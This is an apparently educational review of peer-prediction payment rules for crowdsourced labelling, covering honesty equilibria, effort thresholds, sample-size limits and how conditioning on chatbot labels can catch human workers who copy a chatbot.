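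The researchers studied which starting mixtures of strategies lead a crowd to honesty. These mixtures form honesty's "basin of attraction", and a larger basin means that honesty is more robust. With two labels, H and L, workers could be honest, always say H or always say L. The researchers also fitted models to 104 peer-grading questions from online courses, with two to five possible grades, and tried 100 random starting mixtures for each. In these models, workers could also merge neighbouring grades or shift every grade up or down.

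| Payment rule | Honest basin with two labels | Honest basin on the course questions |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Small, and none where honesty isn't an equilibrium | Small |
| Miller and colleagues' forecast scoring | Small | Small |
| Jurca and Faltings' rule | Small | Not tested |
| Dasgupta–Ghosh, paying only for exact matches | Every mixture with some honest workers | Varies widely between questions |
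| Correlated Agreement | Same as Dasgupta–Ghosh | Among the largest |
| Logarithmic Peer Truth Serum, unlimited peers | Every mixture with some honest workers | Among the largest |
| Logarithmic Peer Truth Serum, three peers | Much smaller | Smaller than with unlimited peers |

Jurca and Faltings designed their rule so that constant answers are not equilibria, but crowds in the simulations often ended up very close to giving constant answers. The logarithmic Peer Truth Serum, an earlier relative of the rule described above, compares how common a label is among peers on the same task with how common it is overall, and it needs many peers per task. Even with 16, the whole crowd can switch to a constant answer if enough workers already give it.

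With two labels, honesty spreads under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule because honest workers outscore those who always give the same answer whenever some of their peers are honest. With more labels, paying only for exact matches gives workers an incentive to report similar labels as one. In one three-label example, the crowd ended up merging two of the labels for almost every starting mix of strategies.

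However, looking takes honest workers no effort in these simulations, so their λ* is effectively zero. When the replicator equation includes effort, honesty spreads only from mixtures in which the honest share is already above λ*. In the example with 3 cents' worth of effort and a β of 50 cents, 44% of all possible starting mixtures meet this condition when half of the photographs are harmless, but only about 0.5% do when 90% are harmless.

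Shnayder and colleagues also had to treat the students' actual grades as honest judgements. Their ranking of the payment rules is probably more reliable than their estimate of the size of any basin of attraction.

### Two workers who learn from their rewards

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) replaces the large crowd with two workers who label a long series of items. In the running example, the requester pays Ana and Ben by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, basing the deduction on the peer's label for the previous photograph. Each worker can report truthfully, report the opposite, always report H or always report L.

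Economists often assume that learners have "no regret", meaning that in the long run they do about as well per task as if they had stuck to the best single option. Feng and colleagues prove that this assumption is too weak to guarantee honesty. Under any payment rule that uses a fixed number of recent rounds, two workers can ignore the photographs, follow a prearranged sequence of labels and still have no regret.

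A positive result applies to workers who keep a running total of what each option would have earned, favour options with higher totals, and become almost certain to choose an option once its lead is large. If seeing a label makes it likely enough that the other worker saw it too, the two workers eventually settle into the same behaviour: either both report the label they saw, or both report the opposite one.

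The proof depends on two properties of the running totals. The total for always saying H never exceeds one point, because each H from Ben that earns Ana a point on one photograph loses her a point on the next. The totals for truth and reversal add up to zero, so at any time at least one of them is not negative. Ana therefore keeps trying the informative options. When she and Ben both lean towards truth, each helps the other earn more points from it. When one leans towards truth and the other towards reversal, both lose points and change strategy.

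Sergey Alexeev found an issue with the convergence claim in the original 2022 theorem, and Feng and colleagues corrected it by adding a condition that the chance of not choosing the leading option must shrink fast enough as its lead grows. Their simulations add little support because they used signal probabilities that violated the theorem's assumptions and counted agreement on a constant label as convergence.

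This model also assumes that looking at a photograph costs the worker nothing. If looking cost 3 cents, the total for truthful reporting would be 3 cents lower for each photograph. Two beginners who tried all four options equally often would gain nothing from looking, because truthful and reversed reports cancel out on average. They would probably learn to stop looking before they learned to report honestly.

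### When workers see more than two shades

So far, we have assumed that a worker who looks at an item sees either H or L. But workers usually form a finer impression of an essay or a photograph, and must decide which impressions to report as H. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model the impression as a number. Workers report H if it is above a threshold and L otherwise. In the main example, each impression is the sum of the item's quality and the worker's own error, and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero.

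Under output agreement, if the requester announces a threshold of 0.1, a worker with an impression of 0.11 is supposed to say H. But a peer's impression has only about a 48% chance of also being above 0.1, so she is more likely to match by saying L. Other borderline workers reason in the same way, and the effective threshold might rise to 0.13 and then 0.16. Eventually everyone says L. A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any error in either direction starts the same drift. Honest reporting is therefore unstable even when workers make an effort.

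Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse but moves the threshold elsewhere. Suppose a teacher wants students to label the top fifth of essays "excellent". A student whose impression of an essay is exactly on the line thinks there is a 69% chance that a peer would put it below the line. Under output agreement, she would withhold the label. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, she compares the 69% with the 80% of all essays that fall below the line. A peer is less likely to call this essay "not excellent" than one chosen at random, so she does better by saying "excellent".

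Other borderline students do the same, and the standard falls until half the essays are labelled "excellent". In this bell-curve example, that is the only stable outcome, whatever standard the teacher announces. Frongillo and colleagues find the same stable threshold under the robust Bayesian Truth Serum and the determinant rule. The labels remain informative but no longer have the meaning the requester intended.

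The outcome depends on how impressions are distributed. If they fall into two well-separated groups, output agreement can also have a stable, informative threshold between the groups. With three well-separated groups, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule has two stable thresholds, and the requester can choose between them.

As a remedy, Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer grades and combining them afterwards. In the bell-curve example, the requester could ask for four grades and use a version of Correlated Agreement that also counts neighbouring grades as a match. The stable thresholds then lie at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The requester can use any of them as the final dividing line, which puts roughly 70%, 50% or 30% of the items in the upper category. The requester still cannot mark only the top fifth.

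Workers in the model do not choose how much effort to make. Frongillo and colleagues expect low-effort workers to be the most likely to move the threshold, because a worker with a clearer impression has more reason to keep to the current threshold. If so, guessing could do lasting damage by changing the standard that careful workers apply.

### Letting weak workers pass

One way to protect the share of workers who make an effort is to let workers decline a task. *Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) studies workers who compare two items and differ in how often they are right. The workers can pass and receive nothing. If they answer, they gain money for matching a peer's answer and may lose money for not matching it.

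Suppose a match earns 10 cents, a mismatch costs 11 cents, and looking takes 3 cents' worth of effort. The requester shuffles the two items separately for each worker, so guesses are coin tosses. Peers are right 80% of the time:

| What Ana does | Chance of a match | Average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, with 80% accuracy | 68% | 0.3 cents |
| Looks, with 70% accuracy | 62% | −1 cent |
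| Guesses | 50% | −0.5 cents |
| Passes | – | 0 |

A worker with 70% accuracy is better off passing, as is anyone who would otherwise guess. The remaining answers come from people who looked and are good at the task, so the share of them who make an effort stays high. If almost everyone starts to pass, the requester at least notices the problem and doesn't pay for worthless labels.

The method requires workers who know roughly how accurate they are and a requester who can take money from them, perhaps by deducting losses from earlier earnings. The requester also needs to know how much money would compensate workers for their effort. Without shuffling, the workers could all match by always giving the same answer. Passing doesn't solve the problem of starting from a crowd of guessers, since a lone worker who looks would match them only half the time and lose money.

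### Finding the right pay by experiment

The calculation of λ* assumed that every photograph takes the same effort. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, let the effort vary at random from one task to the next. Workers know how much effort a task would take them before deciding whether to make it, so they look at the tasks that take less than some cutoff and answer the rest carelessly. The requester knows neither the effort each task takes nor the workers' accuracy.

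Liu and Chen use the Dasgupta–Ghosh reward and prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium at exactly one positive cutoff, under two main conditions. Careless answers must still be right more than half the time, and tasks that need little effort must be at least as common as tasks that need a lot.

Both conditions help to remove the tipping point. Suppose the effort of looking properly at a photograph is valued at between 0 and 10 cents, spread evenly across photographs. Half of the photographs are harmless, β is 50 cents, and a careless glance is right 55% of the time. When peers look properly at a share λ of the photographs, Ana earns an extra 1.25 + 6.25λ cents by looking properly instead of glancing. This extra pay equals her effort cutoff when she and her peers look properly only at photographs that take less than 3.3 cents of effort, which are a third of the total.

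This partial effort is stable. If the crowd looks at only 20% of the photographs, looking is worth 2.5 cents, so workers look at the 25% that cost less than this to look at. The share then climbs back towards a third. If the crowd looks at half, looking is worth 4.4 cents, and the share falls.

The result depends heavily on how often careless answers are right. If they are right only 50% of the time, looking is worth 9λ cents. A crowd that looks at 20% of the photographs then has reason to look at only 18%, then about 16%, and so on down to zero. Careless answers that are right 55% of the time prevent this collapse because peers' answers then always carry some information. Even then, Liu and Chen acknowledge that everyone giving the same label regardless of the task remains an equilibrium, though it earns no bonus.

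To find the best pay, the requester tries different values of β and estimates accuracy from how often workers match. If all workers are right with probability q on either label and their errors are independent, they match with probability

m = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for accuracies of at least 1/2 gives

q = 1/2 + √(2m − 1)/2

A match rate of 68% therefore implies 80% accuracy, and a match rate of 54.5% implies 65%. The requester then chooses the β that best balances the accuracy of the majority label against the total payment.

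Workers might shirk deliberately to make the requester think that higher pay is necessary. To prevent this, Liu and Chen split the crowd into two groups and set each group's pay using only the other group's answers. A worker therefore cannot raise her own future pay by shirking. The requester compares her answers only with those of peers in her own group.

The requester's total loss, compared with offering the best pay from the start, grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

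The match rate can be misleading if the crowd is already shirking. Workers who always say H match 100% of the time, so the formula estimates that they are perfectly accurate. Liu and Chen exclude this case by assuming that workers follow the equilibrium that pays them most. The method can therefore find a good pay level for a crowd willing to coordinate on effort, but it doesn't make the crowd do so.

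### Paying no more than necessary

A requester who knows how workers' observations are related can, in theory, pay them no more on average than the cost of their effort. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two workers who sort pictures of cats and tigers. Cats and tigers are equally common, each worker is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture costs a worker 0.1. The cheapest rule pays each worker 5/32 if their labels match and charges each 5/32 if they differ. Honest workers match 82% of the time, so each earns an average of 0.1, which exactly covers the cost of looking.

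This leaves no room for error. If workers are right 80% of the time, honest work earns about 0.056, and looking at the item is no longer worthwhile. A more generous rule that pays or charges 1 still works if accuracy is above about 66%. Han and colleagues compare the extra payment to insurance against the requester's ignorance.

The extra payment also helps keep effort worthwhile when some peers shirk. If a share λ of the peer's answers rests on effort and the rest are coin tosses, the cheapest rule pays Ana an average of 0.1λ for looking. This covers her cost only when λ is 1, so she won't look if she expects even one guess. Under the generous rule, the threshold λ* is about 16%. Han and colleagues do not calculate these thresholds, but they follow from the example's numbers.

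Han and colleagues' full method starts with generous pay and reduces it as the requester learns. After an initial phase, the requester estimates how the workers' reports are related, adds a safety margin to the payments and keeps that rule for a fixed number of rounds. Each period is twice as long as the one before, and the margin shrinks as the estimates improve. They prove that honest work remains each worker's best choice with high probability, provided everyone else is honest. The total overpayment grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, and they prove that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case.

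The proof assumes that effort costs the same known amount on every task and that workers care only about the current round. It also covers only one worker deviating at a time. In the cat and tiger example, two workers who always say "cat" collect 5/32 on every picture without looking, while honest workers earn only enough to cover the cost of their effort.

The method needs no prior knowledge of how workers see the tasks, but during an initial phase the requester must obtain the correct label for every picture and pay workers for matching it. This phase can be long. Even in the simple cat and tiger example, the paper's conservative formula requires roughly 10,000 correct labels for ten workers, 100,000 rounds and a 5% tolerance for failure.

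## How many tasks do the guarantees need, and what if effort varies by task?

The rewards calculated so far are averages over very many tasks. A worker may share only a few dozen photographs with a peer, so luck has a large effect on pay. Suppose Ana and Ben share 20 photographs under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the usual 80% of photographs harmless and 80% accuracy. If both always look, Ana can expect 0.115 points per photograph, but her actual average will typically differ from that by about 0.10. If Ben looks only half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, she can expect 0.058, and the typical error is still about 0.10. Ben's guessing weakens the correlation the requester is trying to measure without reducing the noise much.

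With 20 photographs, a worker who labels by coin toss would outscore an honest one about 22% of the time if their peers always look at the photographs, and about 35% of the time if their peers look half the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 90 photographs if peers always look and about 370 if they look half the time.

### The smallest possible number of tasks

A requester may still want a rule that is right on average, even if individual payments are noisy. In *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, Kong works out how many tasks such a rule needs if the requester knows nothing about how the two workers' signals are related. The rule must pay truthful reports at least as much on average as any distortion of them, and it must pay zero on average for unrelated reports. Kong assumes that each worker applies one strategy independently to every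 task.

If both workers choose from the same number of labels, n, any rule that meets these conditions and ever gives honest workers a positive average payment needs at least 2n shared tasks. The determinant rule guarantees dominant truthfulness with only 2n. Two labels therefore require four shared tasks, and a five-star rating requires ten.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove the two-label case with a short argument. The chance of any particular set of reports on k tasks is a product of k probabilities, one per task. Average pay is therefore a polynomial of degree at most k in the probabilities of the four possible pairs of labels. Now define

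D = Pr(both H) × Pr(both L) − Pr(Ana H, Ben L) × Pr(Ana L, Ben H)

When the reports are unrelated, D is zero and average pay must be zero too, so D must be a factor of the polynomial. Honest pay can never be negative on average, because a worker could get zero by guessing. But D is positive when the workers tend to agree and negative when they tend to disagree, so the polynomial needs a second factor of D to keep average pay from changing sign. D² has degree four, so the payment needs at least four tasks.

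Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs fewer tasks because its average payment is 2D. It assumes that honest workers tend to agree, and would penalise honesty if they tended to disagree.

No fixed number of tasks is enough when the workers have different numbers of labels. Suppose Ana gives one to five stars and Ben says yes or no. Kong proves that Ana's average pay must then be zero under any rule that meets the conditions. Kong first shows that a worker who leaves an available label unused must earn zero on average. Any relationship between Ana's ratings and Ben's answers could also have arisen if Ana had seen a signal with only two values and chosen her ratings at random based on it. Reporting that signal directly would leave three ratings unused and earn zero on average. Randomising cannot raise her pay, so her ratings on the five-star scale must also average zero pay.

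Unused labels are also a practical problem when both workers have the same list. If the requester offers "violent" as a third label but nobody uses it because the batch contains no violent photographs, honest workers average zero under any such rule.

### What a minimal rule pays

Aznag and colleagues prove that, with two labels and four or five tasks, the determinant rule is the only one that meets the conditions, apart from changes of scale. With six or more tasks, other rules also meet them. One of these multiplies the average payment by a factor that is larger when one label is more common than the other. In the running example this adds 26%, which slightly offsets the low pay for jobs where most photographs are harmless.

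They also find the version of the determinant rule whose payments vary least. With four photographs, it pays Ana 8/3 points if she and Ben both say H on two and both say L on the other two. It pays her the same if she says H and Ben says L on two photographs, and she says L and Ben says H on the other two. If all four combinations of labels occur once each, she loses 4/3 points. In every other case she gets nothing.

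| Ana's strategy, with an honest peer | Chance of gaining 8/3 | Chance of losing 4/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports truthfully | 4.5% | 5.1% | 0.053 |
| Tosses a coin | 3.6% | 7.1% | 0 |

An honest worker is therefore more likely to lose points than to gain them, although they gain points on average. Someone who labels four photographs would learn almost nothing from the payment about whether effort earns more.

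With more photographs, pay under Kong's original version also depends on luck in how the requester divides them into two batches. Ana earned 4 points on the eight photographs in the earlier example. If the requester had put the four photographs that both workers labelled H into one batch, she would have earned nothing, and under some other divisions she would have lost 4 points. Her average over all possible divisions is 0.69 points. Aznag and colleagues prove that paying this average gives the least variable payments of any rule with the same expected pay and number of tasks.

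They also consider rules that do not fix the number of tasks in advance, which can work even when the workers have different numbers of labels. One needs only three tasks on average. The requester starts with two photographs. If Ana gives both the same label and Ben does too, the requester keeps sending photographs until Ana uses that label again, and pays her more the longer this takes. If not, the requester stops after the first two. Ana can raise her pay by avoiding her original label for as long as she is willing to continue. Another rule does not tie pay to the number of photographs, but it needs n + 1 tasks on average.

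### Accepting a weaker guarantee

Four tasks are enough for a requester who mainly wants to stop guessing, whatever the number of labels. Kong gives a rule that applies only if Ana gives photographs 1 and 2 the same label. She then gains one point if Ben also gives 1 and 2 the same label, loses two if his labels for 1 and 3 match, and gains one if his labels for 3 and 4 match. More than one of these can apply at once.

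Under this rule, neither guessing nor swapping labels can raise a worker's average pay. Someone who works honestly on a share λ of the tasks and guesses on the rest earns λ² of full pay, however many labels there are. With five labels, someone who works honestly on half the tasks would earn a quarter of full pay, compared with 1/256 under the determinant rule. But merging labels can raise average pay, as in Kong's three-label example, where merging two labels raises it from 1/12 to 1/9.

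The requester can also accept a small error and learn from the reports which labels go together. Zhang and Schoenebeck, in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, give the number of tasks that Correlated Agreement then needs as growing in proportion to

n³ · log(1/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the most that a worker could gain by deviating from honesty, and δ is the chance that this limit fails. Halving ε requires four times as many tasks, and going from two labels to five requires about sixteen times as many. The minimum of 2n tasks does not apply to these approximate rules. Kong leaves open how close a rule with few tasks can come to the exact guarantee.

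### Guessing only on tasks that look hard

Most of these proofs assume that workers cannot tell the tasks apart before making an effort. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists this among the field's standard assumptions, even though workers in the model decide separately for each task whether to make an effort. If the tasks look alike, a worker can only choose at random which ones to skip, so the guesses are unrelated to anything about the tasks and the formulas from the earlier sections hold.

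Real workers can often see which tasks will be hard. Suppose half of the photographs are blurred, which is obvious at a glance. Half of the clear photographs and half of the blurred ones are harmless, and a careful look is right 80% of the time on either. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then gives these scores:

| What both workers do | Match on the same photograph | Match on different photographs | Average score |
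|---|---|---|---|
| Look at every photograph | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Look at clear ones, toss a coin for blurred ones | 59% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Look at clear ones, say H for blurred ones | 84% | 62.5% | 0.215 |
| Say L for clear ones and H for blurred ones | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Tossing a coin for the blurred photographs halves the score, as before. But workers who report H for every blurred photograph earn more than honest workers and save half the effort. Their reports match partly because both workers can see the blur, and the payment rule treats this the same as agreement about whether a photograph is harmless.

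This habit can also stop workers from making an effort on the clear photographs. If Ben looks at the clear ones and says H for the rest, Ana earns 0.215 by doing the same. She earns 0.25 by saying L for every clear photograph and H for every blurred one, which she can do without examining any of them properly. If she looks at them all, she earns only 0.09.

A requester who knows that blur matters can compare clear photographs only with other clear ones, and blurred photographs only with other blurred ones. A worker who says H for every blurred photograph then earns nothing on that half of the job. But this works only if the requester notices the same features as the workers.

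### Answering with the whole batch in view

Even if the tasks look alike at first, a worker may adjust one answer after seeing the others. Zhang and Schoenebeck point out that people taking multiple-choice tests avoid choosing the same letter many times in a row, and that graders compare assignments with one another. A guarantee that applies to only one task at a time does not cover this behaviour.

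Frongillo proves that truthful reporting is still a best reply under the determinant rule, provided each peer applies the same strategy independently to every task. Suppose there are four photographs in two pairs, and Ana sees two harmless ones in the same pair. Her expected pay for the whole set is zero whatever she reports for that pair, so she cannot gain by changing one label to make her answers look more balanced. If she sees one H and one L in each pair, she does best by reporting both pairs truthfully or by reversing both.

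With three or more labels, some stranger strategies have the same expected pay as honest reporting. Ana could label one batch honestly and, in the other, write "violent" for harmless photographs, "sexual" for violent ones and "harmless" for sexual ones. Her expected pay would be the same, although the second batch would be badly wrong. Like plain reversal, this strategy would save her no effort.

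The condition on peers rules out the agreed H, L, H, L sequence described earlier. Under the four-photograph version of Kong's original rule, two workers who use that sequence earn 1 every time, while two perfectly accurate workers average 1/4 if both labels are equally common. The requester can break up the pattern by shuffling the photographs separately for each worker.

Correlated Agreement has a different weakness. Zhang and Schoenebeck searched numerically for cases in which a worker gains by considering several tasks together, and found some with three labels but none with two. For example, suppose Ana and Ben grade the same two essays. Ana thinks one is middling and the other bad. She knows how likely Ben is to give each grade:

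| What Ana thinks of the essay | Ben says good | Ben says middling | Ben says bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Bad | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Average over all essays | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The requester rewards Ana if her grade for one essay matches Ben's grade for it, and deducts a point if it matches his grade for the other essay. If she calls the middling essay "middling", the reward is 20 percentage points more likely than the deduction (35% against 15%). If she calls it "good", the difference is 30 percentage points (50% against 20%). She therefore gains by exaggerating the contrast between the two essays.

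Zhang and Schoenebeck instead base the deduction on an essay that only Ben graded. Ana knows nothing about that essay, so the comparison is with Ben's overall habits. Calling the middling essay "middling" now gives her an advantage of 15 points, while calling it "good" gives her a disadvantage of 10. They prove that this change, together with separate shuffling, makes truth a best reply to honest peers even for a worker who considers the whole batch. The change works for any rule that rewards agreement on one task, deducts for agreement across tasks and already makes truth a best reply one task at a time.

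It does not guarantee that honest workers earn more than a crowd that coordinates such strategies. For that, Zhang and Schoenebeck introduce the matching agreement rule. The requester takes Ana's label for a shared task, Ben's label for the same task and Ben's label for a task that Ana did not do. Ana gains a point if her label fits Ben's shared-task label better than his other one, and loses a point if it fits worse. If i is Ana's label, j is Ben's for the shared task and k is his for the other, the requester decides by the sign of

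Pr(i, j) · Pr(k) − Pr(i, k) · Pr(j)

With two labels, matching agreement gives the same average pay as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. It improves on Correlated Agreement in the earlier example with harmless, violent and sexual photographs, where Correlated Agreement paid workers 0.115 whether or not they told the two objectionable kinds apart. Matching agreement pays workers 0.122 if they tell the two kinds apart and 0.115 if they merge them.

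Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty under this rule, even if workers consider the whole batch. They also prove that any guessing unrelated to the workers' signals earns zero. The number of tasks needed to learn the necessary probabilities is of the same order as for Correlated Agreement. However, the proof assumes that a worker's signal contains everything the worker knows about a task, so it does not cover workers who can see which photographs are blurred.

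### Workers of unequal ability

The requester needs still more data when workers differ in skill or grading habits, because the labels that go together for Ana and Ben may not go together for Ana and Carl. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the data needed by grouping similar workers. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs, but ten groups form only 55, including each group paired with itself.

The requester puts two workers in the same group if their answers relate in nearly the same way to a third worker's answers. The number of answers needed for this grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers, rather than to its square.

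The result is an approximate form of informed truthfulness with two sources of error. The grouping error, ε₁, is the largest total difference between the delta matrix of two workers and the average matrix for their groups. The learning error, ε₂, comes from estimating those averages with limited data. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no set of strategies can earn a worker more than ε₁ + ε₂ above honest pay. Guessing earns zero on average, so honest work pays strictly more if its pay under perfect knowledge exceeds ε₁ + ε₂. More data reduces ε₂, but reducing ε₁ usually requires more groups.

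This bound can greatly overstate what a dishonest worker could gain. In one of their examples, four workers form two groups with a grouping error of 0.2, and honest workers average 0.233. The bound alone would allow a dishonest worker to gain almost that much more. But the rule uses only the signs of the matrix entries, and in this example the group averages have the right sign for every pair, so the grouping gives dishonest workers no extra gain.

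The small errors in the eight real datasets show that the workers were similar enough to group, but they don't show how the workers would respond to these payments. Like the determinant rule, the method also pays graders who consistently give good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones, because the requester can learn to translate their grades.

### When the right average is not enough

A worker who finishes one batch receives one payment, so it matters whether that payment reflects the quality of the work. Burrell and Schoenebeck call this property "measurement integrity" in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2023). They tested payment rules on simulated and real peer grading to see how closely payments followed the quality of each student's grading and how well the rules withstood strategic reports. Most of the rules measured quality poorly, and those that measured it best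 were easy to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how students grade improved some rules in both respects. A rule that makes honesty the best choice on average can therefore be a poor basis for ranking workers or deciding whom to rehire.

Bonuses and prizes can also change which strategy is best. If the requester uses the Peer Truth Serum in the running example and Ana's peers are honest, she earns 0.47 points for a match on the common label H, earns 2.13 for a match on L, and loses one point for a mismatch. She averages 0.265 points by working honestly and zero by always saying L.

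Now suppose the requester ignores the average and pays Ana a bonus for each photograph on which she scores more than one point. Only a match on L scores that much. Her chance of the bonus is 16% if she works honestly and 32% if she always says L. A high enough target for a whole batch can also favour always saying L. If the bonus requires ten points over ten photographs, her chance is about 1.3% with honest work and 1.6% if she always says L. A modest target, such as finishing above zero, favours honest work.

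*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) aims for the stronger guarantee that no strategy has a better chance than honesty of reaching any given score, a guarantee that Chen and colleagues' rule gives for rankings. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores, whether the reward is a fixed rate, a bonus or a prize.

The requester can give labelling rules this guarantee by turning the score into a lottery, an idea Miller and colleagues had already suggested. In the example, scores run from −1 to 2.13. The requester could add one to Ana's score, divide by 3.13 and use the result as her chance of winning a fixed prize. She then wins about 40% of the time if she works honestly and 32% if she guesses, whichever label she guesses. Since she can only win or lose, the strategy with the best average score also gives her the best chance of the prize.

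However, the lottery makes pay a worse measure of her work. It shrinks the gap in pay between honest work and guessing relative to the random variation in an honest worker's pay, so the requester needs about twice as many photographs to detect the gap equally reliably. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* gives ways to apply the lottery that lose less of this information, and a separate rule for two labels that has the stronger guarantee without a lottery.

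## What happens when low-effort workers copy the same source or collude?

The multi-task rules pay nothing for guesses because guesses match as often on different photographs as on the same one. But if Ana and Ben both show each photograph to the same chatbot and report its answer, their labels match more often on the same photograph than on different ones, just as the labels of two careful workers do.

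Suppose half of the photographs are harmless, and Ana and Ben are right 80% of the time when they look. The chatbot has a usual answer for each photograph, which is right 70% of the time. Whenever someone asks, it gives the usual answer with probability 95% and the other answer with probability 5%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then gives these scores:

| What Ana and Ben do | Match on the same photograph | Match on different photographs | Average score |
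|---|---|---|---|
| Both look | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both copy | 90.5% | 50% | 0.405 |
| One looks, the other copies | 60.8% | 50% | 0.108 |

Two copiers earn more than twice as much as two honest workers. The copiers would still earn 0.405 if the chatbot's usual answers were no more accurate than coin tosses, because the score depends only on how often the labels match. The determinant rule squares the ratio between the two payments, so it pays copiers about five times as much as honest workers.

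A lone copier among honest workers earns 0.108 points, less than an honest worker but a lot for almost no effort. Copying becomes more attractive as it spreads. Once about 20% of the peers' answers come from the chatbot, a copier outscores an honest worker even before counting the effort saved. If looking costs 3 cents' worth of effort and a point is worth 50 cents, as in the earlier example, copying is the better choice once slightly more than 3% of the peers' answers are copies.

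### Comparing photographs that the chatbot labels alike

Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester also get labels from a chatbot. The requester sorts the photographs into two piles by the chatbot's label, H or L, and applies Correlated Agreement within each pile, so the photographs used for a match and its deduction come from the same pile. Ana's score is the average of her scores in the two piles, weighted by pile size.

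If Ana's copied answers always matched the requester's chatbot labels, she would give every photograph in a pile the same label, so her score would be zero. Comparing blurred photographs only with other blurred ones worked the same way.

In the example, the chatbot sometimes changes its answer, so conditioning on the requester's labels removes most of the copiers' advantage but not all of it:

| What Ana and Ben do | Match on the same photograph | Match on different photographs in one pile | Average score |
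|---|---|---|---|
| Both look | 68% | 52.3% | 0.157 |
| Both copy | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.077 |
| One looks, the other copies | 60.8% | 58.7% | 0.021 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that this ordering is enough to deal with the naive strategies described at the start, which mix honest answers with noise or copied ones. They measure how strongly two sets of labels, A and B, are related once the requester's labels Z are known:

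I(A; B | Z) = Σ Pr(z) · Σ |Pr(a, b | z) − Pr(a | z) · Pr(b | z)|

The first sum runs over the chatbot's labels and the second over all pairs of labels the two workers can give. The result is twice the average score. Their condition is that I must be larger for two honest workers than for either two copiers or a copier and an honest worker. If everyone works honestly, they then score higher than under any combination of naive strategies. A mixture of honest work and copying can't score higher than its best component, so the proof only has to compare the three rows of the table.

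The guarantee compares an honest crowd with other crowds, and a worker can still earn more by copying when most peers already copy. If everyone else copies, Ana earns 0.077 by copying and 0.021 by looking. But ignoring effort, copying now scores higher only when more than 71% of the peers' answers are copies, up from 20%. When effort is included, with the same cost of effort and pay per point as before, that threshold rises from about 3% to about 40%.

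### Workers who blend their own judgement with the chatbot's

A worker could also look at each photograph and adjust their answer after seeing the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues need much stronger assumptions to rule out any gain from this. Once the requester's labels are known, a copied answer must provide almost no further information about the truth, and two copied answers must be almost unrelated to each other.

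"Almost" must be taken strictly. If these relationships differ from zero by only 0.01, the theorem allows a dishonest worker to gain up to 0.28 on the measure above when there are two labels. With five labels the bound is 3.25, about twice the measure's maximum.

In one version of a counterexample from Zhang and colleagues, Ana and Ben disagree on one photograph in ten, always because she sees H and he sees L. Both of their chatbots label all of the disputed photographs H. If Ana and Ben each report L only when their own judgement and their chatbot's answer are both L, their reports always match, and their average score rises from 0.28 to 0.32.

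This example violates one of the paper's assumptions, that a worker's judgement and the chatbot's answer are related only through the true answer. When Ana sees L, her chatbot never answers H, whatever the truth is. The conclusion still holds in an example that satisfies the assumption. Suppose 20% of the photographs are objectionable, and Ana and Ben each notice half of these and never flag a harmless one. Their chatbots each answer L on 20% of the photographs regardless of the truth, and both answer L on 7%, compared with the 4% expected by chance. Honest work then scores 0.08 and copying scores 0.06. If Ana and Ben each report L whenever they see L or their chatbot answers L, they score 0.102, although most of the photographs they flag are harmless.

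Blending saves no effort, since the worker still has to look at the item. Zhang and colleagues consider it closer to malice than to laziness, and think that detecting it may require checking many answers against the truth.

### Tests on real labels

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on two collections of human judgements. The first has 3,459 social media comments about political news. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic. The second has 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers to the same prompt, rated on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". Two ordinary workers and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, rated each pair.

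They then had five chatbots label everything three times. One set stood in for the requester's labels, and the other two for the answers of two copiers.

The strong assumptions failed because copied answers stayed related to each other and to human answers after conditioning, even when all three sets came from the same model. The weaker condition mostly held when the requester and the copier used the same model, but copied answers often kept much of their correlation with human answers when the models differed.

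The exception was GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, where two GPT-4 copies had a conditioned correlation of 0.256, against about 0.225 for two people. So even under the conditioned rule, a crowd that all copied GPT-4 on this task would earn more than an honest crowd. GPT-3.5 was close to being another exception on toxicity, at 0.161 against 0.167 for two people.

Nobody knows which workers in such datasets really cheated, so Zhang and colleagues made up their own cheaters. They treated the original answers as honest and replaced some of the workers with three kinds of simulated cheater:

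- copiers, who reported a chatbot's label on every task;
- random cheaters, who drew labels at random in proportion to how common each label was;
- biased cheaters, who gave the most common label on 90% of tasks and a random one on the rest.

Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd. The researchers scored everyone and calculated the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With GPT-4 as the copiers' source, the average results were:

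| Judgement | Correlated Agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned Correlated Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
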